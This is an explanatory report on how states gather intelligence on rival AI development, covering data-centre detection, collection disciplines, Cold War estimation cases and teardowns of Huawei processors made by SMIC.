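# Intelligence collection on foreign AI development

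## What states want to know about a rival's AI, and how they find out

Intelligence on foreign AI is a branch of scientific and technical intelligence, which follows other countries' research, technology and weapons, mainly to avoid technological surprise. The CIA was worrying about Soviet "artificial-intelligence" in 1964, well before the technology succeeded, according to Mulligan's *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026). The subject's high priority is more recent. In June 2026 the American president ordered the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, to prioritise collection and analysis on foreign AI (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Governments classify most of what they do in this field, so the public record consists largely of official definitions, proposals for what agencies could do, and estimates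 by private researchers who work from commercial satellite images and published documents.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. To train one, a developer runs thousands of processors for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers to fit a vast body of data. That takes AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series; data centres to house and cool them; electricity; data; researchers; and algorithms, meaning the designs and training methods that determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power, usually called compute. Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates by dividing a chip's peak operations per second at 8-bit precision by those of an H100. The White House's "AI technology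 stack" consists of hardware and related infrastructure, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications. It leaves out people, who are among the things a foreign intelligence service would most like to know about.

Large data centres are the easiest part of a rival's AI development to see from outside, because their operators cannot hide the heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers to remove the same amount of heat from a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. Few ordinary buildings of that size have such equipment. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The evidence for a detection threshold of 10 megawatts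 is thin. It comes from a single open-source classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

Tracing AI chips to their owners through sales is easier than finding the buildings that hold them. When Koopmanschap and Barten drew on data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the group had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had identified the buildings that held only 15% of them. Its coverage has since grown. By September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*, it was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power, though this share isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, which counted chips.

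Researchers, data and training methods are harder to observe than compute. Outsiders can identify researchers by name, employer and publications, but lose sight of their work once they stop publishing. Purchase contracts may reveal what data a developer uses, and a model's behaviour may reveal distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. An improved training method may be only a few pages of code. Unless the developer publishes it, outsiders can at best infer it from a model that performs better than they would expect given its compute.

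### The collection disciplines

American intelligence agencies sort their collection by type of source. *What is Intelligence?*, a public guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists six disciplines, but imagery and geospatial intelligence overlap so heavily that this section counts them as one, leaving five.

Human intelligence is information gathered from people. Overt collectors such as military attachés do most of this work, according to ODNI, although the public associates it with spies. A senior engineer can know how the last training run went and what the next one is for, and Beijing appears to worry about losing that knowledge. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that China requires some leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before they travel abroad. In September 2026 the authorities extended the rule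 to some spouses and children to keep know-how and sensitive information from the United States. The curbs suggest what Chinese officials fear, but they do not show that any foreign service has recruited such a person. The CIA's public Mandarin-language campaign has lately addressed soldiers, according to CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*.

Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. Successful intercepts rarely become public, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests targeting AI developers, data centres and chip producers to find hidden compute. An intercepted message from an engineer would reveal, for example, that chips were failing, which a photograph of the building could not show.

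Imagery is the intelligence discipline that outsiders can check for themselves. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite pictures to follow a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 water vapour hung over some of Building 1's cooling towers, which suggested that the building was running. Building 4 had towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. By 12 May cars were parked in front of Building 4 and its fans showed the coloured fringes that moving blades leave in a satellite picture, so Epoch AI counted it as operational and raised its estimate of the site's capacity from 19,000 to 41,000 H100-equivalents. Infrared pictures also show heat, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using them to find undeclared sites. Diplomats call a state's own satellites and sensors "national technical means" when it uses them to check a treaty partner.

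Measurement and signature intelligence covers most other sensors, which detect physical traces such as vibration or radiation. Geophysical sensing, which picks up disturbances travelling through the ground, is one proposed way to find hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it, like satellite imagery, to be less effective at finding small sites, but they did not study it closely.

Open-source intelligence uses material that anyone may lawfully obtain. At Horinger, for example, a local government announced that Building 2 had passed a completion filing around 23 September 2026. Images from August had shown little construction activity at the building. Epoch AI added three months to the filing date for fitting the servers and estimated that the building would open on 22 December.

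### Four questions that need different evidence

Debates about a rival's AI often conflate four questions: what the rival has now, what it could build by a given date, what it intends, and whether it is running a secret project. A good answer to one can be useless for answering the others.

The evidence of what a rival has now is physical and fairly good. Analysts can count data centres, trace chips, and test any model the rival has released. Those tests establish only a minimum for its ability, since the developer may be withholding a stronger model. Epoch AI put Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, but that figure doesn't show how well the chips work or what they are used for. A leak may be more useful than another photograph for judging performance. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a transcript in which DeepSeek's founder discusses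 Huawei's AI systems and his own company's computing infrastructure, though analysts still need to check such a transcript against technical papers and supply data. ChinaTalk argues that Washington can't know how China uses its compute without something like a rule requiring providers to identify their customers.

Forecasts of what a rival could build by some future date depend on evidence about bottlenecks. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would give Nvidia roughly 99 times Huawei's total computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply, it would match Nvidia's memory but have only about 11% of its computing power. However, an error in either ratio would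 change the estimated lead by the same proportion.

Forecasts for a single site need more assumptions. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger in early 2028. It assumed that Building 6 would take about as long as earlier buildings, that it would have room for 100,000 of a particular Ascend chip, and that Huawei would fill about 76% of that room. Agencies can check such assumptions by asking suppliers, watching construction or obtaining production plans. The *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025) from SCSP, an American non-profit that works on technology competition with China, urged agencies to collect intelligence on future development as well as current technology.

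A rival's computing capacity doesn't reveal its intentions, because the same data center can train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or work for an army. States learn about intentions mostly from human sources and intercepts, which can reach budgets, orders, internal plans and private conversations. Official documents are a partial substitute. A rival that buys chips may not be pursuing the same goal as the state watching it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus have Chinese developers racing along other axes of progress. If so, even a perfect count of Chinese chips would mislead analysts who assumed the goal was the same. Intentions can also change faster than buildings, since those at Horinger each took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, while a government can give the chips inside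 a new task in an afternoon.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests looking for secret projects by watching for AI researchers whose behaviour changes abruptly, companies that look like fronts, and unexplained data centres. Each is an indicator, a sign that makes a hidden activity more or less likely without proving it. A researcher who stops publishing, for example, may have changed jobs. Monitoring electricity use on the grid could miss even a large project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and notes that some naval reactors produce that much, so a determined state might power its project off the grid.

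Failing to find a secret site is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The number of chips without a known owner, on the order of a million, sets a rough upper limit on the size of such a site. Their analysis concerns hidden buildings, but a secret project could also occupy part of a known data centre, and even a complete map of sites would not reveal it.

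### Collection, analysis and warning

Collection is the gathering of material. *How the IC Works*, an official American guide, calls this material raw intelligence because nobody has yet thoroughly examined and evaluated it. Analysis turns it into a judgement about what is probably true and how sure one can be. Warning means telling decision-makers early and clearly enough that they can act. ODNI describes the intelligence cycle as direction, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination, with no separate step for warning. Dissemination comes closest, but a report can reach all the right people without alerting any of them.

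Collection, analysis and ministers' attention to the findings can each fail while the other two work. Suppose a laboratory trains an important model in a small, ordinary building and publishes nothing, so collection fails. Competent analysts will report that they do not know, and attentive ministers will believe them, but the model will still surprise them.

Horinger shows how analysts could misread even good images. Anyone who assumed Building 4 was running because it had cooling towers would have credited Huawei in March 2026 with more than twice the compute that Epoch AI thought was in operation. An estimate based on land area would also have been too high, because it would have included the site's North Zone. Builders began clearing that zone at the same time as the other two, but it lacks the cooling capacity that points to AI work.

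Intelligence warning can fail even when the facts are public. DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models openly in December 2024 and January 2025, yet an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, treats them as a surprise from which American intelligence should learn. Excessive alarm does harm too. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recalls that several Manhattan Project scientists came to blame inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress for the less-than-cautious way they had built the atomic bomb. It adds that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI. The DeepSeek episode looks like an underestimate, so always adjusting estimates in the same direction would not have worked.

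### How AI differs from a missile as a target

Training an AI model involves nothing like the test flight of a new long-range missile, which other states can watch. The missile has to fly before its designers can rely on it, and it radios measurements back to them during the flight. American signals intelligence includes such transmissions in a category called foreign instrumentation signals. After testing, the missile needs launchers, which analysts can count.

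The developers are also private firms. Usher, Kurata and colleagues (2024) argue in *Intelligence Innovation*, a study published by SCSP, that industry now leads governments in innovation, while American agencies were built around collection disciplines, with the National Security Agency formed for signals in 1952 and a single agency for mapping and imagery in 1996. China has had to adjust its travel rules to the same shift. 黃 reports that the rules used to apply mostly to executives of state companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some top academics, and now also cover start-up founders. An intelligence service that spent decades learning how ministries and weapons institutes work has to follow companies that may be only a few years old and have commercial reasons to exaggerate what they can do.

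Some of those companies publish a great deal, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. But the companies choose what to release and when, and they can stop.

Civilian use of the same hardware makes data centres with military uses harder to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Electricity records also show other steady loads, such as cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have identified 137 in the United States alone. Most large, hot buildings that use a lot of power have an innocent explanation, and a data centre can do civilian work one day and military work the next, so analysts who find such a building must still work out what it is used for.

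Algorithms cause the most lasting difficulty. They leave almost nothing to photograph, and their improvement undermines the use of satellite imagery. Koopmanschap and Barten note that as training methods get better, a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability, and that techniques that tolerate slow connections let it spread the work over several small sites. Both trends shrink the relevant buildings towards the sizes at which satellite detection stops working.

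## Cold War intelligence on Soviet science and weapons

Historians can check Cold War estimates against the facts, which nobody can yet do for estimates of Chinese AI. The American government has declassified many of the papers, and Soviet witnesses and archives have supplied much of what was missing. In the five cases most relevant to AI, American officials and scientists overrated the rival three times and underrated it twice. One of the five is about wartime Germany, and it is included because many of the people who investigated the German bomb went on to watch the Soviet Union.

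### The German bomb

In 1942 American physicists began to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb before they did. Nuclear fission, the splitting of the atom's nucleus, was discovered in Berlin in 1938. Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, recounts that leading scientists warned the president that Germany had a head start of perhaps two years. They had almost no direct evidence. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, traces such fears to the way scientific intelligence works. Analysts can't count future discoveries the way they count tanks, so they estimate what a country might build from the general quality of its scientists. German physicists were very good, but by the end of 1942 they had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, and Germany never built the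 industry to make one.

The Alsos mission, which the US War Department set up in 1943, sent soldiers and scientists close behind the front line, and sometimes ahead of it, to seize laboratories, papers and physicists. Its scientific chief from May 1944 was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the French and German scientists. He had no part in the American bomb project, so he could not reveal its secrets if the Germans caught him.

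The early evidence was weak. In Rome in June 1944, an Italian physicist showed an American agent a letter in which Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of the German physicists, said his laboratory was in a "woody region" of southern Germany. In Paris in August, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose cyclotron German physicists had been using, told the mission that Germany had made little progress with uranium. He was right, but more or less by accident. Goudsmit later wrote, as Houghton notes, that Joliot-Curie plainly knew nothing about what was going on in Germany.

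In November 1944, the Alsos mission reached Strasbourg and found German papers showing that Germany had no atomic weapon and lagged far behind even in reactor research. Goudsmit credited speed, because his teams arrived before anyone could remove the documents or prepare the witnesses. The conclusion was sound because it rested on Germany's own records, but getting them required an invasion. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) still describes Heisenberg as "on the verge of building a bomb" when he was captured, which the Alsos findings contradict.

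Early in 1942, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred from foreign journals that American fission research had become a secret military project. He had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei occasionally split spontaneously, and while serving as an air force lieutenant he visited a library in Voronezh to see who had followed up the result. He found no follow-up work, and the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. That April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. His inference was right, since American physicists had agreed in 1940 to withhold such papers. The evidence was strong because a whole field, including its best-known researchers, had stopped publishing at about the same time in a country where physicists normally published. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the Allied work, so Flerov's letter was at most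 one of the things that influenced Stalin.

### The Soviet bomb

The CIA's first estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb was closer to the truth than its later ones. In October 1946, its Office of Reports and Estimates gave a range of 1950 to 1953. In July 1948, the analysts wrote in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that mid-1950 was the earliest date even "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated those dates in July 1949 and again on 24 August, five days before the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb. Burr reports in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that the same office was still giving mid-1953 three days before President Truman announced the test, because it had become so detached from the scientific side of the work.

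The mistake came from a reasonable argument about uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up the world's rich ore, with a uranium content of 50 percent or more, while the Soviet Union had to use ore that often contained 1 or 2 percent. Western governments also restricted exports of the equipment for processing it. The CIA's analysts estimated Soviet uranium reserves from prewar geological surveys and assumed that the export controls were working. In June 1947 they concluded that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942, and added the time the Americans had needed from that point. The shortage was real, but since 1946 the Soviets had been mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

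A source in eastern Germany had given the analysts good reason to doubt the surveys. An engineer from a chemical works near Bitterfeld reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The entire United States then made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had one plausible use, turning uranium ore into metal, and shipping papers from July 1947 showed three railway wagons of it bound for a Soviet uranium plant. According to Steury, the monthly shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts wrote in June 1947 that the calcium appeared to point to two plutonium reactors, but they set the idea aside because, by an old estimate, known Soviet uranium reserves could not feed reactors of that size. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that analysts trained in physics may have been uneasy with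 reports from secret agents.

By the summer of 1949 the evidence had improved, but the estimate was still wrong. In a State Department cover note to the July estimate, R. Gordon Arneson wrote that positive intelligence now supported what had been "educated guesses". The agencies had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which one type of reactor needs. If the Soviets relied on that type alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The earlier date of mid-1950 was based on signs of a finished chemical plant that looked suitable for extracting plutonium. There were "not even low grade rumors" of reactor-grade graphite, which another type of reactor needs. Arneson warned that his readers could not dismiss a graphite reactor, and one produced the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

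He also explained that military planners placed "a premium on being safe", so the estimators assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. Even so, the earliest date they gave for a Soviet bomb was ten months too late. One reason is that they based their timetable on the American project. After Hiroshima the Soviets knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they were developing theirs. The Soviets also had a published American account of the project, and plans of the plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. The CIA's estimators did not believe that espionage had helped the Soviets.

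### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Sputnik followed in October. Many Americans came to believe that Moscow would soon have far more ICBMs than Washington. Khrushchev encouraged this belief, announcing in February 1959 that mass production had begun, and CIA analysts accepted his claim as fact in a June 1959 paper. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints a formerly secret essay in which two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, compare the forecasts with the actual number of launchers.

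| Soviet ICBM launchers | Agencies' forecast, February 1960 | Air Force dissent, February 1960 | Agencies' forecast, June 1961 | Agencies' forecast, September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

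The agencies understood the missile itself, known in the West as the SS-6, rather well. They learned a good deal from radar and intercepted test signals, and they got the weight of the warhead right. They could also count tests. A panel of American missile experts had expected 20 to 30 launches between November 1958 and July 1959, but the Soviets made only 15, so the panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace and was not a crash effort. None of this showed how many missiles the Soviets would deploy. Since the Soviets kept testing the SS-6, the analysts assumed that they meant to field it widely. But it was a poor weapon. Crews could not keep its super-cold fuel in the tanks for long, and each site needed an enormous amount of supporting equipment. Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to field only a few and wait for a smaller successor, a decision the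 agencies missed.

By August 1960 the intelligence agencies disagreed about what the lack of evidence meant. In that month's estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they admitted that they could not identify a single operational launch site beyond the test range. They still offered three possible programmes, giving 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963, and chose among them largely by reasoning about Soviet strategy. The CIA had asked American contractors what a missile programme involves, and calculated that a force of 500 would require as many as 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had seen any sign of them. Army intelligence argued that this absence was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Air Force intelligence replied, in effect, that the collectors were looking in the wrong places, which no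 one could disprove because American aircraft had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

Each service's estimate also served its budget interests. Bird and Bird observe that the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, exaggerated the most. The Army and Navy gave lower, more accurate figures, but these suited them too because they competed with the Air Force for money. Politicians also used the supposed missile gap. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, and Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that he did not know the truth until he became president.

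Satellites settled the matter after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, which ended flights over their territory. In August, the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable film of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Its pictures were much less sharp, but that mattered little because the agencies needed to show that something was absent, which meant looking nearly everywhere. They also needed to know what to look for. Launch sites in the field turned out to resemble those at the test ranges, which U-2 pilots had already photographed, so analysts could recognise real sites and rule out suspected sites that did not match.

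In the September 1961 estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely deployment areas, and they lowered their count of current launchers to between 10 and 25. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had reported that spring that the missile gap was a bluff. Parkinson and Potter think his word would not have been enough without the photographs. The agencies now based their forecast for mid-1963 on the sites under construction and the time each took to finish, and the true figure of 91 fell within their range. The Air Force still dissented, expecting about 250. The new photographs also confirmed an older estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, most of them within reach of Western Europe, which had caused much less excitement.

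### Biological weapons in civilian institutes

Photographs did far less to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, and within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose institutes and factories made vaccines and other medicines. Many of them also worked on weapons that used the germs of plague, anthrax and smallpox. Satellite photographs could show the buildings, but not whether a fermenter inside was growing anthrax for a vaccine or a bomb, and vaccine makers also have good reasons to own high-security laboratories.

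American agencies did suspect a Soviet biological weapons programme, and they got a strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people near a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some prominent American scientists found the explanation plausible for years. In 1992, 13 years after the leak, President Boris Yeltsin conceded that the military was responsible. Two years later Matthew Meselson of Harvard, who had earlier leaned towards the meat theory, and his colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

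Western agencies were right that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they badly underestimated its size for some fifteen years because only the work inside the buildings revealed it. They learned the scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a large network that was still active. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, followed him to the West in 1992 and put Biopreparat's staff at about 30,000. Defectors sometimes exaggerate, but British and American inspectors who visited Soviet sites in 1991 saw enough to support the main point of these accounts.

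### The alarm over Soviet cybernetics

The nearest precedent for today's worry about AI was the American scare over Soviet cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In the Soviet Union, cybernetics grew into a movement to apply mathematics and computers to almost everything, and the Communist Party wrote it into the party programme in 1961. Soviet enthusiasts proposed a national network of computer centres to gather economic data and steer the whole economy. Slava Gerovitch, a historian of Soviet science, describes the American reaction in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009).

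The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. On 15 October 1962 its head, John Ford, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the defence secretary's house. The meeting ended when news arrived of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Five days later, the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger warned Robert Kennedy that by 1970 the Soviets might have a new kind of industry run by "self-teaching computers". If America went on neglecting cybernetics, he wrote, "we are finished". CIA analysts reported in 1964 that architects were drawing up plans for the Moscow centre of a planned Soviet computer network, and in 1966 they listed 350 computer centres that "might become nodes" in it.

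In Moscow, however, the institute in charge of the economic network worked in a few crowded rooms without a computer. Its first machine, which arrived in 1967, was slow and unreliable, and the institute installed it in a local high school because it had no building of its own. Its first network joined two computers. Most Soviet computer centres had only one machine and no link to any other centre, and Lithuania had nine computers in total in 1968. When the economists asked the defence ministry to share the network it was building, the ministry refused, saying that both sides would lose their funding if they cooperated.

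Gerovitch concludes that CIA analysts mistook the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticians for government policy. The documents they read were genuine, but the people who wrote them were campaigning for a reform that much of the Soviet bureaucracy opposed and eventually stopped. A count of working machines would have been a better guide than speeches. The agency did not entirely agree on the issue, since Ford sent Schlesinger his warning as a private citizen and the CIA took no official position on Soviet cybernetics at that point.

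Outsiders corrected the error fairly quickly. At the end of 1962 President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to form a panel of leading specialists. One of them, the economist Kenneth Arrow, judged that Soviet mathematical planning went no further than what American corporations were already doing. Another member, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, recalled that the panel called the CIA's report "a fairy story", although a frightening verdict would have brought his own field a great deal of money. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 and could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant. The warnings continued, and an Air Force officer was still writing in 1967 of a "cybernated" command centre in Moscow that might rule the world. American AI research received generous military funding from 1963, but Gerovitch only notes the timing and does not show that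 the scare caused it.

### Team B and the habit of inflation

Outside review can also make an estimate worse, as a later experiment showed. In 1976 critics of the CIA persuaded its director, George H. W. Bush, to let a group of outsiders, Team B, review the agency's evidence on Soviet strategic forces. Its best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, consisted largely of people who already thought the agency underrated Soviet ambitions. They had a fair point that analysts tended to assume Soviet leaders reasoned like Americans. But they treated gaps in the evidence much as the Air Force had in 1960. Having found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, they suggested that one might already be in service. They also expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers, a new model, by early 1984, but the actual number was 235.

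Wiesner's panel did better mainly because of its members. They knew the technology at first hand, and any gain for them would have come from raising alarm, which makes their scepticism more credible. Team B's members had been chosen because they disagreed with the CIA, so their disagreement was predictable.

Intelligence services want funding, opposition parties want an issue, and analysts generally suffer more for missing a danger than for inventing one, so all of them have reason to exaggerate threats. These incentives were strong in the missile gap, but they did not stop the CIA from expecting the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, or Western governments from underestimating Biopreparat. The overestimates began with the reputation of German physics, Khrushchev's boastful speeches and the promises of Soviet cyberneticians, while the underestimates concerned secret work that Soviet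 officials kept silent about. Five cases chosen for their interest cannot show which error is more common, but they do give some reason to distrust an estimate that depends heavily on what a rival says about itself.

### What carries over to AI

Data centres look countable, as Soviet launchers eventually proved to be. But a launcher was close to being the threat itself, since each one could fire a missile at an American city, while computing power is an ingredient, as uranium was. In 1947, analysts identified a real bottleneck in the Soviet programme, assumed that export controls had closed it, and then rejected evidence of calcium shipments because it implied more activity than the bottleneck allowed. Analysts who estimate Chinese AI capability from the supply of chips or memory could make the same mistake. The best protection is a separate measure that rises with actual activity, as the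 calcium shipments did, most likely electricity use or cooling. If the two measures differ, the supply figure may be the wrong one.

The American timetable misled analysts in 1949 who were estimating when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The leading developer's timetable would probably mislead analysts of AI in the same way, because a developer that comes second already knows that a capability is achievable. It can read the leader's papers, hire people who have done similar work, or train on the leader's outputs. It still has to build data centres and find chips, so it saves more time on research than on construction.

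AI development is harder to observe from outside than missile deployment but easier than biological weapons work. Analysts can recognise a large data centre from above, as they could an ICBM site, but the work inside is as well hidden as it was at a Biopreparat institute. A training run also leaves nothing like the fallout from the first Soviet bomb, which an American aircraft collected within days. The useful precedent for a hidden AI project is Pasechnik, who revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme after working in it.

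A silence like the one Flerov noticed would be informative in AI too, but only where researchers normally publish. The CIA heard in March 1948 that no useful science of any kind was coming out of the Soviet Union, and analysts could not infer work on bombs in particular from a silence that general. If Chinese laboratories that now publish freely all stopped writing about one training method within a few months, analysts would have evidence closer to what Flerov found in Voronezh.

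Dual use helps analysts more with AI than it did with Biopreparat. Biopreparat's medicines were partly a cover, and a foreign laboratory would have learned little about its weapons from studying them. With AI, the civilian product and the capability analysts want to assess are largely the same thing. A company that wants customers has to let people use its model, so foreign governments can use it too. American analysts had no comparable access to Soviet missiles such as the SS-6.

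Such tests would have shown within weeks that the cybernetics scare was exaggerated, because the Soviet enthusiasts had almost nothing to test. Their example is a good reason to separate Chinese plans and speeches about AI from what Chinese developers have built. But it doesn't justify dismissing Chinese AI, because Moscow's planners had a single computer in a high school, while Huawei's site at Horinger alone holds the equivalent of tens of thousands of H100s.

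## What chip teardowns show about China's semiconductor industry

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone in late August 2023. Its published specifications did not name the processor, The Express Tribune reported. On 4 September TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and sells its analyses, announced that the processor was a Kirin 9000s. Huawei's chip arm, HiSilicon, had designed it, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had made it with a 7-nanometre process called N+2.

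American officials had not expected this. In 2020 their government had cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best processors, and in October 2022 it had restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China when the phone went on sale. Three weeks later she told a House committee that the government had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale". One phone could not show whether it could. Officials should have been less surprised, because SMIC had been shipping chips made with an earlier 7-nanometre process since 2021, and analysts had reported it in 2022. However, the known example was a bitcoin-mining chip, which is much simpler than a phone processor.

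### How a teardown works

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that competes with TechInsights, has published an unusually full account of a teardown. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes how the firm's laboratory examined the Kirin 9030, a chip that Huawei put in its phones two years after the Mate 60 Pro.

In these phones the memory sits on top of the processor in a single package. Analysts X-ray the package to measure the pieces of silicon inside, called dies, while they are still intact. They then open the package and read the markings. In one phone the memory dies were marked K4L2E165YD, the code for a fairly modern Samsung part. Another phone had memory from CXMT, China's main memory maker, in a package dating from week 45 of 2025. Markings are less helpful for the processor. The die in the Mate 60 Pro is marked Hi36A0 GFCV120, according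 to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*, but that is HiSilicon's part number and does not identify the factory.

Next the analysts expose the circuits and photograph them. TechInsights ground down the Kirin 9030 for its study, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. Analysts can then identify the processor cores and memory blocks and measure the area of each.

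To see individual transistors, analysts cut very thin slices of the chip and put them under an electron microscope. A modern transistor has upright fins of silicon, which carry the current, and a gate that crosses them and switches the current on and off. Because the gate runs at right angles to the fins, analysts need cuts in both directions. Some of the SemiAnalysis images cover a strip only 320 nanometres wide, so it is easy to mistake which part of the chip they show. One cut meant to show graphics circuits had rows with three fins of one type and five of the other, which is an odd pattern for logic. A chemical analysis showed that the cut had landed in a neighbouring block of memory.

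In the last step, analysts measure the pitch, the distance from one repeated feature to the next, of the fins, the gates and each layer of wiring. They then compare the results with chips whose maker they already know. SemiAnalysis used a cheap MediaTek phone chip that TSMC makes with its N6 process. TechInsights found that the Mate 60 Pro's processor had finer features than SMIC's 14-nanometre chips and coarser features than 5-nanometre chips, and that its gate, fin and wire pitches fitted 7 nanometres. It attributed the chip to SMIC based on "various identifying features on the die", which its public statement did not list. Layout habits can identify a manufacturer. SMIC's N+2 process and its successor N+3, for example, both place three wires over every two gates in one layer, while TSMC's N6 places one wire over each gate.

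These findings come from a handful of slices, and Ahmad and Wagner warn that their smallest measurements are approximate. The identification of the process is more certain than any single measurement, because two competing laboratories both concluded that SMIC made the Kirin 9030 with N+3.

### What "7-nanometre class" means

The 7 in "7-nanometre" is a label for a generation of processes, not a length on the chip. A process counts as 7-nanometre if its pitches and transistor density are close to those of the processes TSMC and Samsung introduced under that name. There is no official threshold, but the examples here have gates 57 to 63 nanometres apart and roughly 90 to 115 million transistors per square millimetre. Engineers usually calculate density from the size of two standard circuits, a simple logic gate weighted at 60% and a storage element weighted at 40%.

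| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (nanometres) | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Height of a logic cell (nanometres) | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Pitch of the lowest wires (nanometres) | 40 | 32.5 | about 40 |
| Million transistors per mm² | roughly 93 | 113 | 108 |

The N+3 and N6 figures are SemiAnalysis measurements. The N+2 pitches are calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner give, and the N+2 density is a rough calculation from the size of N+2's cells.

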